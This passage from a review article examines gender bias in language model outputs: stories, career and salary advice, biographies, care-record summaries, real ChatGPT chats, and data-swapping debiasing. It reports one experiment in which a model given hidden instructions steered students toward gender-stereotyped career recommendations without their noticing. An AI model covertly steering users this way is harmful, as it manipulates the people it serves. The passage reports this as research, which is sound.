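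The word "transgender" may also be a stronger cue than "male" or "female". Few students mention being transgender when asking for a list of universities, so the models may have treated the mention as a clue to the student's interests. That would help explain the recommendations, but it wouldn't make them useful to a transgender student who wants to study computing.

A much weaker cue can also change the advice. In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) used Italian, in which word endings often show a speaker's gender. A man who is undecided about a degree is "indeciso" and a woman is "indecisa". They asked 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to suggest five degrees, and changed only the gendered words. For one pair of prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested computer engineering to both students, but its other suggestions included medicine for the man and nursing for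 the woman. An analysis that grouped medicine and nursing under "health" would have missed this difference.

Benedetto and colleagues scored each list from 0 to 15 for how many science and technology degrees it contained and how high they ranked. They compared distributions of scores by the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between the feminine and masculine versions was 1.20 points. Replies to prompts with no sign of gender were 0.36 points from the masculine version and 0.86 from the feminine one, so the models' default advice was closer to their advice for men. Italian uses masculine forms for people in general as well as for men, so the masculine wording may be a weaker cue than the feminine one.

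The men's lists also covered a narrower range of subjects, so steering can limit men's options too, for instance by making psychology less likely to appear. Word endings alone produced up to 76% of the shift seen when prompts also included names, so deleting names from requests would leave much of the problem in place. Newer models were not always better, as Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

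### Whether gaps survive pooling

In the bedtime stories and the negotiation advice, the gaps remained after averaging because most of them were in the same direction. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, got a different result with a more varied set of questions. They collected 434 real questions about education, jobs, investments and health from Reddit, Quora and the finance site MarketWatch, and wrote a male and a female version of each. They gave both versions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and small versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

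They define "entropy bias" as a difference in how much information the replies contain. They estimated this from the variety of words, using Shannon entropy and two related measures. When they pooled the questions in each of the four categories, they found no consistent gap. Only one of the 48 comparisons was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance alone.

They then asked each question 50 times per gender and tested each question separately. The share of questions with a significant difference ranged from 1% to 38%, depending on the model, category and measure. Chance would produce about 5%. GPT-4 Turbo's share was between 1% and 9%, so it shows little sign of a real effect. For Llama 3's answers to health questions, the share was between 30% and 38% on all three measures, which is far too high to be chance.

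Opposite gaps may have cancelled out in the pooled results, as Prabhune and colleagues suggest. The pooled test was also less sensitive. It used one reply to each version of a question and did not compare the two versions directly, so the large differences between questions could hide a small difference between genders. Finding no pooled gap is therefore weak evidence that the models treated women and men alike.

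Prabhune and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which reply in each pair was more informative, without telling it the genders. It judged one reply more informative in at least 93% of pairs and favoured the men's replies in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and category. However, the man's reply always came first, so a bias toward the first text would have produced the same pattern. A judge comparing one reply from each side will also usually find some difference, even between two replies to the same prompt.

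Entropy is a poor measure of topic, because a reply about engineering and one about early childhood education can have equally varied vocabularies. A model could pass this test in every category and still recommend different careers to women and men.

### What paired prompts establish

The main strength of paired prompts is that they identify a cause. Real women and men who ask for career advice may differ in occupation, experience and plans, but two versions of a prompt differ only in the cue. If the replies differ by more than chance, the cue caused the difference. To measure chance variation, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) submitted the same essays for feedback twice without changing the gender. Any effect of gender has to exceed the variation between those two sets of feedback.

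When paired prompts produce different outputs, the cause is the wording that changed, which may convey more than gender. A first name, for example, can also suggest age, class or ethnicity. Born and colleagues reduced this problem by using several names for each gender, but all were names that Americans associate with white people. Paired prompts also don't show how the association got into the model. Born and colleagues could not determine from their experiment whether the salary gap came from pretraining, post-training or some other source.

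Paired prompts don't establish harm either. Muthukumarana and colleagues say that their results do not show psychological harm to children, or that the models exaggerate differences found in human-written stories. Born and colleagues did not test whether anyone followed the advice. Still, a salary target that is $15,915 lower could more plausibly lead to harm than a difference of half a word in a bedtime story.

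The size of a gap in an experiment is also a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use. Born and colleagues deliberately gave the models little information about the candidates, so gender was one of the few things that could influence the advice. A real user might mention a current salary or a wish to work from home, which could shrink the gap. However, stating an engineering background did not stop the social-policy suggestions in the degree experiment. Many real requests contain no gender cue, and Prabhune and colleagues had to add one to some of their forum questions.

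A paired comparison of outputs for women and men can't detect a preference that applies to both. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model with neutral instructions wrote career essays that gave stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of the women and the same share of the men. The gap was zero, even though stereotypically female occupations were almost absent for both.

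## Experiments that state a topic and observe the gender

These experiments specify a job, a place or a kind of character and record which gender the model supplies. In most occupations, recent models write about women more often than men, and more often than labour statistics would suggest. Ranking the occupations by how often the characters are women still gives much the same order as human stereotypes do. Some of the same models write about men more often when a story involves no job.

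### More women, in a familiar order

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Gemma and Llama, to write the opening of a story about a person with a given job. They requested 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 per model, and used a program to infer each main character's gender from the name. The program was correct for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories they checked by hand.

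Women were typically the main characters in 65% to 80% of a model's stories, and sometimes more. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. Every model's stories also had a lower share of men than labour statistics, by an average of 14 to 29 percentage points per occupation.

The researchers then ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared each model's ranking with two others. One came from American labour statistics, and the other from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. The measure was Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of occupations and calculates

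τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order.

All ten models agreed more closely with the human ratings than with the labour statistics. Tau averaged 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the statistics. Ignoring ties, a typical model put about 82% of pairs in the same order as the ratings and 78% in the same order as the statistics. The difference is small, and for GPT-4o the two values are almost equal (0.57 and 0.54).

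Some of it may come from the labour data. The official categories are broader than the rated jobs, so "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one employment figure. A ranking with many tied figures can't match a model's finer distinctions, even if those distinctions are accurate.

A model can write about far more women without changing how occupations rank by their share of women. If it triples the odds of a woman in every job, a job with 10% women rises to 25%, one with 50% to 75%, and one with 90% to 96%. Gadhia and colleagues found roughly this change in OLMo 3, where post-training tripled the odds of a woman and left the ranking largely intact. If the target is parity, such a shift moves the mostly male jobs closer to it and the balanced and mostly female jobs further away.

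Models from 2023 also followed perceptions more closely than statistics. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested four of them on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". The models were three to six times as likely to choose the occupation that fitted the stereotype. They overlooked the ambiguity in 95% of the items, but recognised it when asked directly. The sentences already contained the pronoun, so this test could not have revealed an excess of women.

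### Who is represented and how

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, separately measured how many women and men models write about and how the models describe them, which a count does not show. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for biographies and imaginary profiles of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender, and inferred the gender from titles such as "Ms." and pronouns.

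On average, the models wrote about more women than men, even in mostly male occupations. The share of women was higher in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 than in GPT-3.5, and it did not fall in mostly female occupations, so the newer models were not simply closer to parity. Non-binary people never appeared in the texts from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o-mini included them in texts about only 28 of the 63 occupations.

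The comparison with GPT-3.5 is slightly uncertain because the researchers excluded texts with no identifiable gender, which made up about a fifth of GPT-3.5's texts and 6% of GPT-4o-mini's.

To study how the models described people, Mickel and colleagues kept generating texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt. This took about 1,000 texts on average. They skipped occupations in which either gender appeared less than 10% of the time, which left fewer than 36 occupations. They also generated texts from prompts that asked for a woman or a man.

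Next, they found the distinctive words in each set of texts, using a modified version of the log-odds method with a prior, and removed the pronouns. They compared the resulting word lists through embeddings:

CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) Σ_c min_t d(c, t)

score(C) = CH(C, T_F) − CH(C, T_M).

C is the list of distinctive words for one gender when the model chose the gender itself. T_F and T_M are the lists from prompts that asked for a woman and for a man. The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity of two words. The first formula averages the distance from each word in C to its nearest word in T. A negative score means that the words in C are closer to those the model uses when asked for a woman.

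For every model and occupation tested, the score was negative for the women and positive for the men, so the models described women and men differently. The scores for both genders were further from zero in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, which suggests that the descriptions became more gendered while the share of women rose. The evidence for this change is weak because the p-values, 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men, were only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the eligible occupations differed between models.

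First names may also have inflated the scores. The published word lists for software engineers include "jason" and "ellie", and embeddings tend to place names of the same gender close together. But names can't explain all of the difference, because words such as "empathy" and "yoga" were more common for women across many occupations, and "sports" and "basketball" were more common for men. "Diversity" and "advocate" were also used mostly for women.

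The biographies of software engineers show how this can become a difference in topic. When the prompt stated the gender, distinctive words for men included "github", "databases" and "startup". Those for women included "algorithms", but also "stereotypes", "bias" and "underserved". Some of the women's biographies were apparently about being a woman in software as well as about software.

Mickel and colleagues warn that adding women without changing the descriptions may spread stereotypes. Suppose 40% of a model's female engineers do diversity work, compared with 10% of its male engineers. If the share of women rose from 20% to 70%, women doing diversity work would rise from 8% to 28% of all engineers, but women doing other work would also rise, from 12% to 42%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developer cares more about women's visibility in engineering or about how the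 biographies describe them.

### Stories that avoid gender

A model can also leave a character's gender unstated. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) examined this in *Neutrality Bites*, using stories about talking animals. They gave each model prompts in which an animal says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and asked it to continue the story in up to three sentences. They collected 23,800 stories from six models, using seven animals and several randomness settings. They used a program to find the pronouns that referred to the animal, and checked 200 stories by hand.

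In 57.2% of the stories, the model called the animal "it" or only repeated its name. The animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same story, always set at a river:

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
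| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write about a female animal. That figure compares the models' stories from all four settings with a survey that covered only the river setting. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the gap for that setting is nearly fivefold. Male animals were also less common in these stories (31.6%) than in the survey, but the drop was much smaller.

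Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutral language may make the imbalance worse, but the differences between models give this little support. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often yet had the highest female share among the animals it did gender, while GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often and had one of the lowest shares. The experiment does show that avoiding gender did not produce balance. Counting only neutral stories as successes would rank Mistral second, although only nine of its 4,200 stories had a female animal.

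Gender also varied widely by animal. More than half of the female characters were cats. Only 8 of 3,400 bears were female, and birds were almost always called "it".

Stories that aren't specifically about animals also lean male. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for simple children's stories without specifying the characters' jobs or any other detail about them. They counted gendered words, including names, and subtracted the female share from the male share. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini, so male words made up 72% and 73% of the gendered words. Only the smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 whose stories received the lowest quality ratings, was close to even.

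These same two models mostly produced female main characters when Chen, Zhan and colleagues specified an occupation. Masoudian and colleagues counted words about every character, not just the main one, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A claim that language models overrepresent women, or men, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of request.

For GPT-4o, adding a stereotypically feminine trait such as empathy to the request lowered the gap by an average of 0.21, and adding a masculine one such as assertiveness raised it by 0.10. So a trait can act as a topic in these experiments, even when the prompt includes nothing about work.

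### Places, and merely walking past them

The gender a model supplies can vary within a broad topic, such as public space or the home. Su and colleagues collected answers about 62 urban places from six models, which associated some places with men and others with women in both settings. In public space, the models linked sports fields, gyms and pools to men, and beauty salons, shopping malls and hospitals to women.

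The researchers asked about each place 30 times. Depending on the model, the answers showed a statistically significant preference for one gender in 32 to 62 of the 62 places. A forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference, and the wording also affected the answers. Reversing the order of "men" and "women" had a particularly large effect on Llama 3, changing its answers by an average of 55 percentage points compared with other wordings. When the researchers pooled five wordings, every model's answers still showed a significant preference in at least 28 places.

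The roles of women and men also differed between private and public places. Su and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories in which a man and a woman meet, and used GPT-4o to label each character's role. In private places, men more often led and women more often supported them. In public places, women led more often, and about half of the men only observed.

In all of these tests, the person is in the place. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether a place affects the gender a model gives a person who has nothing to do with it. The study used 124 concepts that people associate with one gender, including shops, occupations, sports and academic fields. For example, someone shops at a cosmetics store in the direct version of a prompt and walks past it in the indirect version. The control for the indirect version mentions only someone walking down the street. The model then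 has to give the person's likely gender.

For female-associated concepts, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% in the control to 34.8% in the indirect version. Across all 124 concepts and nine models, the shift toward the stereotype was 73% as large in the indirect version as in the direct version.

Chen, West and Gonen also measured the shift in next-word probabilities, before the model had written anything:

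ΔLOR = log[P(F) / P(M)] with the concept − log[P(F) / P(M)] in the control.

P(F) and P(M) are the total probabilities of words such as "she" and "he". The researchers reversed the sign for male-associated concepts, so a positive value always means a shift toward the stereotype. The average was 0.81 for the direct version and 0.66 for the indirect one. Shopping at the store therefore multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2, and walking past it by about 1.9.

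The indirect result is more revealing than the direct one. Guessing that a cosmetics store's customer is a woman may be reasonable, since most of them probably are, but walking past the store is almost no evidence about a person. The models seem to be responding to the words in the prompt, regardless of whom those words describe. A separate test that didn't involve gender supports this explanation. When told that Henry likes koalas, the models gave answers about Michael's favourite food that were closer in meaning to koalas.

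The experiment has some limits. Eight of the nine models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were very short and asked for a gender outright. Neutral places, such as coffee shops, also slightly raised the odds of female words when someone merely passed them, so part of the increase for cosmetics stores may come from the wording. The effect may also not hold for every kind of story. In the animal stories, only 1.8% of the animals sent to the kitchen were female, a smaller share than at the river.

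Researchers who compare jobs should keep the rest of the scene the same. If the nurse in a prompt passes a flower shop and the mechanic passes a hardware store, the shops could account for some of the difference in gender.

### Groups of related jobs

In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) had nine models complete sentences about people with 436 English and 813 Italian job titles, such as "she is a motorcycle driver and she is". The prompts state the gender as well as the job, so they measure how a model describes people in a job, not whom it chooses for the job.

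Two annotators labelled the topics of 4,500 completions. In English, the broad topics were similar for women and men. Personal identity, which included family life, was the topic of 23% of the completions about women and 21% of those about men. Physical appearance was less common but differed more, at 4% for women and 1% for men.

In a finer comparison, Casula and colleagues converted the completions to embeddings, sorted them into clusters of similar texts, and checked which of 41 groups of jobs ended up together. Texts about similar jobs tended to fall into the same clusters when the gender was the same, but largely did not when the genders differed. The same-gender effect was close to zero when averaged over all pairs of different job groups, because similar jobs clustered together and dissimilar ones did not, so the average alone would have hidden this pattern.

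Even 41 groups may be too few, because one of them combines legal, social and cultural professions, which would hide any difference between lawyers and social workers. The researchers did not analyse individual job titles, although their published data would allow it.

In Italian, the job could also override the gender in the prompt. The models changed the person's gender in 36.6% of the annotated Italian completions, compared with 0.33% of the English ones. They usually changed it to masculine, and never changed it when the prompt was masculine. The Italian figure includes prompts with gender-neutral spellings such as "avvocat*" for a lawyer, which the models often processed incorrectly, so it overstates how often they changed a woman to a man.

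### Whether post-training explains the extra women

Several of these studies suggest that the share of women is large because developers overcorrected an old bias during post-training, but most infer this from comparisons between unrelated models.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with GPT-2 XL, which made 82% of its main characters male. GPT-2 XL is a much smaller model from 2019, with different training data and no comparable post-training. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different results. Mickel and colleagues drew a similar inference from the contrast with older models, but say they cannot confirm the cause because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini. Finkley and colleagues suspect that post-training also encouraged neutral language about animals, but accept that pretraining data or model design could be responsible.

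A proper test compares a base model with its own post-trained version. Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Gadhia and colleagues makes this comparison while letting the model choose the gender and counting the women and men in each occupation. Its results support the explanation, since most of the increase in women appeared after post-training began. But the study covers one model family and 15 occupations, and it can't show that the developers intended the change.

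Other comparisons of base and post-trained models concern how they describe people or which places they associate with them:

- In Llama 3 8B, Su and colleagues found that post-training increased the association with women in some places but left the main pairings, such as women with kitchens, largely unchanged.
- Casula and colleagues found that gender affected job descriptions less in post-trained models. The word "mother" disappeared from the ten most distinctive words for women in the post-trained versions of Gemma, Mistral and two sizes of Llama. In Italian, however, post-training made the descriptions of women less focused on ambition and competence.
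- In OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found that stories about women became less positive after post-training, by roughly one standard deviation on a measure of sentiment. If stories about men changed by the same amount, this would not alter the gap between them.

The effects on who appears and how they appear can therefore differ, even within one model. Chen, West and Gonen measured next-word probabilities only in base models, so the associations with shops and sports must have existed before post-training.

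Post-training also can't have made models favour women in every kind of text. The post-trained version of OLMo 3 that Finkley and colleagues tested wrote about male animals 3.6 times as often as female ones. They suggest that developers have paid attention to stories about people at work but not to stories about animals. This would explain why GPT-4o favours women in workplace stories and male characters in animal stories, but the difference could equally come from children's books in the training data. Running the animal prompts on the publicly available base version of OLMo 3 would help separate the two explanations.

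## Evidence from real requests, case records and student writing

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in these experiments and often gave the model little information besides gender. Most chatbot users give more detail and make narrower requests. Studies of real chats, care records and student essays test whether gender still changes the content under those conditions. The effects they found range from almost none to large.

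### Replaying real chats under different names

ChatGPT can save details from earlier conversations, most often the user's name. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. To test whether the name affected the answers, they had six OpenAI models answer the first message of real chats again under different stored names. They used 15 women's and 15 men's names, all common in the United States, and discarded the few messages that revealed the user's gender.

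GPT-4o compared about a million messages with a list of 66 tasks, such as "write cover letter" and "debug code", within nine domains, such as employment and technology. About two-thirds fitted none of the tasks.

GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It saw two replies to the same message, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without knowing which was which. It then decided whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. When the researchers revealed the genders, GPT-4o called nearly any difference harmful, even if they swapped the labels. The score for a message is

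h = P(the pair fits a harmful stereotype) − P(the pair fits the reverse).

The subtraction removes pairs that look like stereotypes by chance. Suppose a reply can have only two topics, and the judge considers it harmful to give the first to women and the second to men. If the first topic has probability a for women's names and b for men's, then

h = a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b.

In this simple case, the score equals the difference between the two topic shares. It would be about 45 percentage points for the "ece" request, and it is zero whenever the name has no influence. Across the 66 tasks, reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes in GPT-4o mini's replies, whereas the two would be equally common by chance.

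### Small averages and the tasks behind them

GPT-4o mini's average score was a fraction of 1% in every domain. OpenAI puts the overall rate at about 0.1%, rising to about 1% in some domains for older models. Requests for stories had the highest rate of any task. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the worst results, and the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

The overall average hides the result for stories because it weights all tasks within a domain equally, and all domains equally. Story writing is one of eight entertainment tasks, alongside riddles and trivia questions. If stories scored 0.8% and everything else scored zero, the average would be 0.1% for entertainment and about 0.01% across all nine domains. A parent who used ChatGPT only for stories would face a rate about 70 times the overall average. Many of the other tasks, such as solving a maths problem, leave almost no room for gender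 to change the subject.

A model could also get a low score while writing about different topics for women and men, because differences that the judge considers harmless count as zero. Eloundou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o look for any consistent difference, harmful or not. In 100,000 chats, it judged the reply for the woman's name to be the simpler explanation 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the differences it found were in tone or detail, but some were in content. For example, career advice for men's names covered long-term planning slightly more often.

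The harm scores have better support from human raters than these other differences do. For about 50 pairs of replies, the average judgement of 40 people correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4o's rating, and the two leaned the same way for 90% of the pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people about equally well, so the agreement does not depend on an OpenAI model judging OpenAI's replies. However, the researchers favoured short texts to save the raters' time, and agreement may be lower for long stories. People agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about features such as simple language.

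OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had added the method to its standard evaluations. The task-by-task results above cover only models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### What women and men ask for

Name-swapping keeps the request the same, but women and men may make different requests. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) inferred gender from first names. In November 2025, Indian users with typically feminine names leaned towards self-expression, practical guidance and writing, while those with typically masculine names leaned towards technical help and information seeking.

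Among ChatGPT users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names also rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. In the same worldwide data, writing and practical guidance were again relatively more common among these users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users with feminine names now account for most usage worldwide, although masculine names still dominate in countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh.

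The mix matters for reading OpenAI's charts. The latest ones, in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), cover September 2026 and show what share of the messages on each topic came from each group. This is the gender mix within a topic, not the topic distribution for a gender. To compare the topic distributions, one has to allow for how many messages each group sends:

P(topic | woman) / P(topic | man) = odds of a woman within the topic / odds of a woman overall.

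Suppose women send 40% of all messages in a country and 50% of those about self-expression. The chart would show an even split for self-expression, but the topic would be 1.5 times as common in women's messages as in men's.

First names are an imperfect guide to gender, and OpenAI does not release the conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, avoided both problems by collecting 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also stated their gender. The gender differences mostly ran in the same direction as in OpenAI's data for India, but none of those on OpenAI's 24 topics was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Two other differences were significant: coursework made up 26% of women's conversations in India and 18% of men's, and men in Brazil talked more than women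 about programming and technology.

This is only weak evidence against OpenAI's pattern. The participants included 427 women, 50 of them in Pakistan, and a few heavy users can dominate a topic. All the participants did paid online work and may not resemble other users. The results also suggest that a worldwide average could hide gaps that run in opposite directions in different countries. In Brazil, coursework made up 12% of women's conversations and 23% of men's, although that gap could be due to chance.

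### What a name swap leaves out

The topics of ChatGPT's replies can differ between women and men because they ask for different things, or because the model answers the same request differently. Let x be a request, t the topic of the reply, and F and M female and male users. The total gap for a topic is

P(t | F) − P(t | M) = Σₓ [P(x | F) − P(x | M)] P(t | x, F) + Σₓ P(x | M) [P(t | x, F) − P(t | x, M)].

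The first sum comes from the requests and the second from the model's response to gender. Name-swapping can detect only the second. For example, if programming makes up 20% of men's requests and 12% of women's, and ChatGPT always stays on topic, the share of replies about programming will differ by eight percentage points, but a name swap will find no effect.

A developer has little reason to remove the first part, since people presumably want answers to the questions they asked. But the parts are harder to separate than the formula implies, because a request can itself contain a gender cue. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that groups also differ in writing style, and that their method misses any effect of style on the replies. When Van Koevering and Field rewrote real requests in two styles, the style affected the replies but an added name did not. Replaying only the first message also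 can't show whether small differences build up over a long conversation.

### Summaries of care records

A model should have less freedom to choose subjects when it summarises a text than when it writes a story, because the source already determines them. Rickman (2025) tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Llama 3 rewrote each description with the person's gender swapped. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, from 2019, and Gemma and Llama 3, from 2024.

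Rickman left out records that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. For the rest, he counted words from four lists. The table shows how much more often the words appeared when the summary was about a man:

| Theme | BART | T5 | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 0.0% | +1.3% | +4.7% | −0.6% |
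| Mental health | +6.0% | −3.3% | +8.1% | −0.6% |
| Physical appearance | +1.5% | −1.6% | +9.9% | −0.5% |
| Subjective language | +5.7% | +3.8% | 0.0% | −1.3% |

After correction for multiple tests, the differences were significant for Gemma's first three themes and for BART's subjective language, which covers words such as "rude" and "excessive". Llama 3 showed no significant difference in any theme or individual word.

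Gemma's summaries named men's conditions more directly than women's. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary for a woman with the same record mentioned "subsequent health complications". Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It also often began women's summaries by describing the document instead of the person, so the word "text" appeared nearly twice as often in them as in men's.

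These gaps arose mainly because the summaries left out women's conditions. Rickman checked 54 medical terms across all the summaries and found only 18 cases where a model had added a term that was not in the record. Gemma could therefore change the balance of topics without inventing anything, and a reader who has only the summary would find that hard to notice.

The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treat every word as independent even though each record contributed six summaries per gender. But Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 artificial case notes, where Gemma wrote more about health when the subject was a man and Llama 3 showed no gender difference. He did not test whether social workers would offer less care after reading Gemma's summaries, but councils allocate care by need, so a summary that omits a woman's diagnosis could affect the care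 she receives.

Models have more freedom when they invent the patient. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven models that generated health records for 20 diseases. For five of the models, the gender mix differed significantly from the real one in 17 or 18 of the diseases. All five matched the real mix for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and prostate cancer, two diseases whose patients are almost all of one gender. The test specified the disease and measured the gender of the invented patients, so its results are not directly comparable with Rickman's.

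### Students writing with a biased assistant

A person writing with a model's help may correct its gender associations or adopt them. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan for an imaginary student after reading a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers randomly assigned the undergraduates to write without AI, with Llama 3.3 70B under neutral instructions, or with the same model under hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical occupations.

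They counted a recommendation as stereotypical if people of the subject's gender held more than 60% of the jobs in that occupation in American labour statistics. They also used a trained classifier to find "agentic" sentences, which describe independence, goals or achievement:

| Assistance | Stereotypical occupation | Agentic sentences about men | Agentic sentences about women |
|---|---|---|---|
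| None | 45.0% | 75.0% | 63.2% |
| Neutral model | 39.0% | 67.6% | 64.4% |
| Biased model | 71.4% | 72.3% | 48.1% |

The biased model mostly changed the careers that students chose for women. Students in the biased group recommended a mostly female occupation in 70% of the essays about women, compared with 15% in the neutral group. For men, the share of mostly male occupations rose only from 62% to 74%. On its own, the model gave 93.5% of the women a mostly female occupation under the biased instructions, so the students did not simply copy it.

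The evidence on agentic language is weaker. The gap between essays about men and women was twice as large with the biased model as with no AI, but each figure in the table comes from only about 20 essays, and the increase is less than two standard errors. There is stronger evidence that the gap was larger with the biased model than in the neutral group.

No student in either AI group reported unusual suggestions. Those who used the biased model rated its influence on their career recommendations at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.7 in the neutral group. The researchers suggest that students may unknowingly internalise stereotypes this way. The experiment can't show that, because nobody wrote a second essay without the model. The students may just have accepted suggestions that seemed reasonable.

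The researchers also biased the assistant deliberately, so their results show that a biased assistant can influence what people write, but not that ordinary assistants do so. The neutral model did not increase stereotyping, and there is no good evidence that it reduced stereotyping either, since 16 of 41 essays written with it recommended a stereotypical occupation, compared with 18 of 40 written without AI. The study used one model at one university, and 72% of the students were men.

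### Why the effects differ in size

OpenAI's rate of 0.1% is the net share of reply pairs that a judge considers harmful stereotypes. It is not directly comparable with the bedtime story result, in which sons' stories had 8.5% more agency words, because that figure measures a difference in word frequency whether or not anyone would object to it. Gemma's differences of 5% to 10% in the care summaries are similar in size to those in the bedtime stories, although the care records were real, so using real material does not by itself make the effect small.

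How much freedom a request leaves the model probably matters more. Story writing had the highest rate of harmful stereotypes in OpenAI's study, and it is also the task most like the constructed prompts. By contrast, someone who asks ChatGPT to fix an error in a program has already chosen the subject.

The strength of the gender cue also differs. A request for a story for "my daughter" makes her gender part of the task, whereas a stored name is background information. When users enter their names in ChatGPT's settings, the model is also told that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. The cue was strongest in the student experiment, where the biased model was explicitly told to use gender.

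These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in models, cues and measures, so their results can't separate them. Researchers could count agency and communion words in replies to real story requests, changing only the stored name. This would show how much of the bedtime-story gap remains in ordinary use.

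## Debiasing experiments: changing the training data or the training objective

A developer can try to weaken a model's gender associations by changing its training data or its training objective. Both can lower bias scores on the standard benchmarks, though often only slightly, and they sometimes reduce accuracy. Their effect on the topics a model writes about is largely unknown.

### Swapping genders in the training text

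The best-known change to the training text is counterfactual data augmentation. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, described a program that takes a list of word pairs, such as he/she and actor/actress, and replaces each listed word in the training text with its partner. The model then trains on both the original text and the swapped copy.

Some sentences can be gender-swapped by changing only the gendered words. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) gives the example "She is a mother of two kids and works as a software engineer". The program changes "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". The training data then includes software engineering and having two kids once with each gender.

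If n(F, t) and n(M, t) are the numbers of texts about women and men on topic t, both become n(F, t) + n(M, t) once the swapped copies are added. For example, a collection with 800 texts about female paediatricians and 200 about male ones would then have 1,000 of each. The same happens for surgeons and every other subtopic, listed or not, because the program needs a list of gender words, not topics. Complete swapping therefore produces parity at every level of detail, and so also erases the real differences between specialties.

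In practice, the swap is never complete. "Her" can become "him" or "his", so the program has to parse each sentence. Some of Lu and colleagues' pairs are poor matches, such as governor/matron and tutors/governesses. Changing "the governor signed the budget" to "the matron signed the budget" changes the topic as well as the gender.

Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth would not become King Elizabeth. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) points out that this exception can reinforce bias. If a text about Tom says he is a powerful executive, the copy is identical to the original, so the model trains on the link between "he" and "executive" twice.

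To solve this, Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped the names too. They took the 2,500 most common American names for each gender and paired names that were similar in frequency and in how strongly they indicated a gender. If the program replaced James with a very rare woman's name, that name would appear almost only in contexts that used to be about men and would become a new signal for those contexts. Instead of duplicating each document, they swapped it with a probability of one half, which gives the same balance on average without repeating any text.

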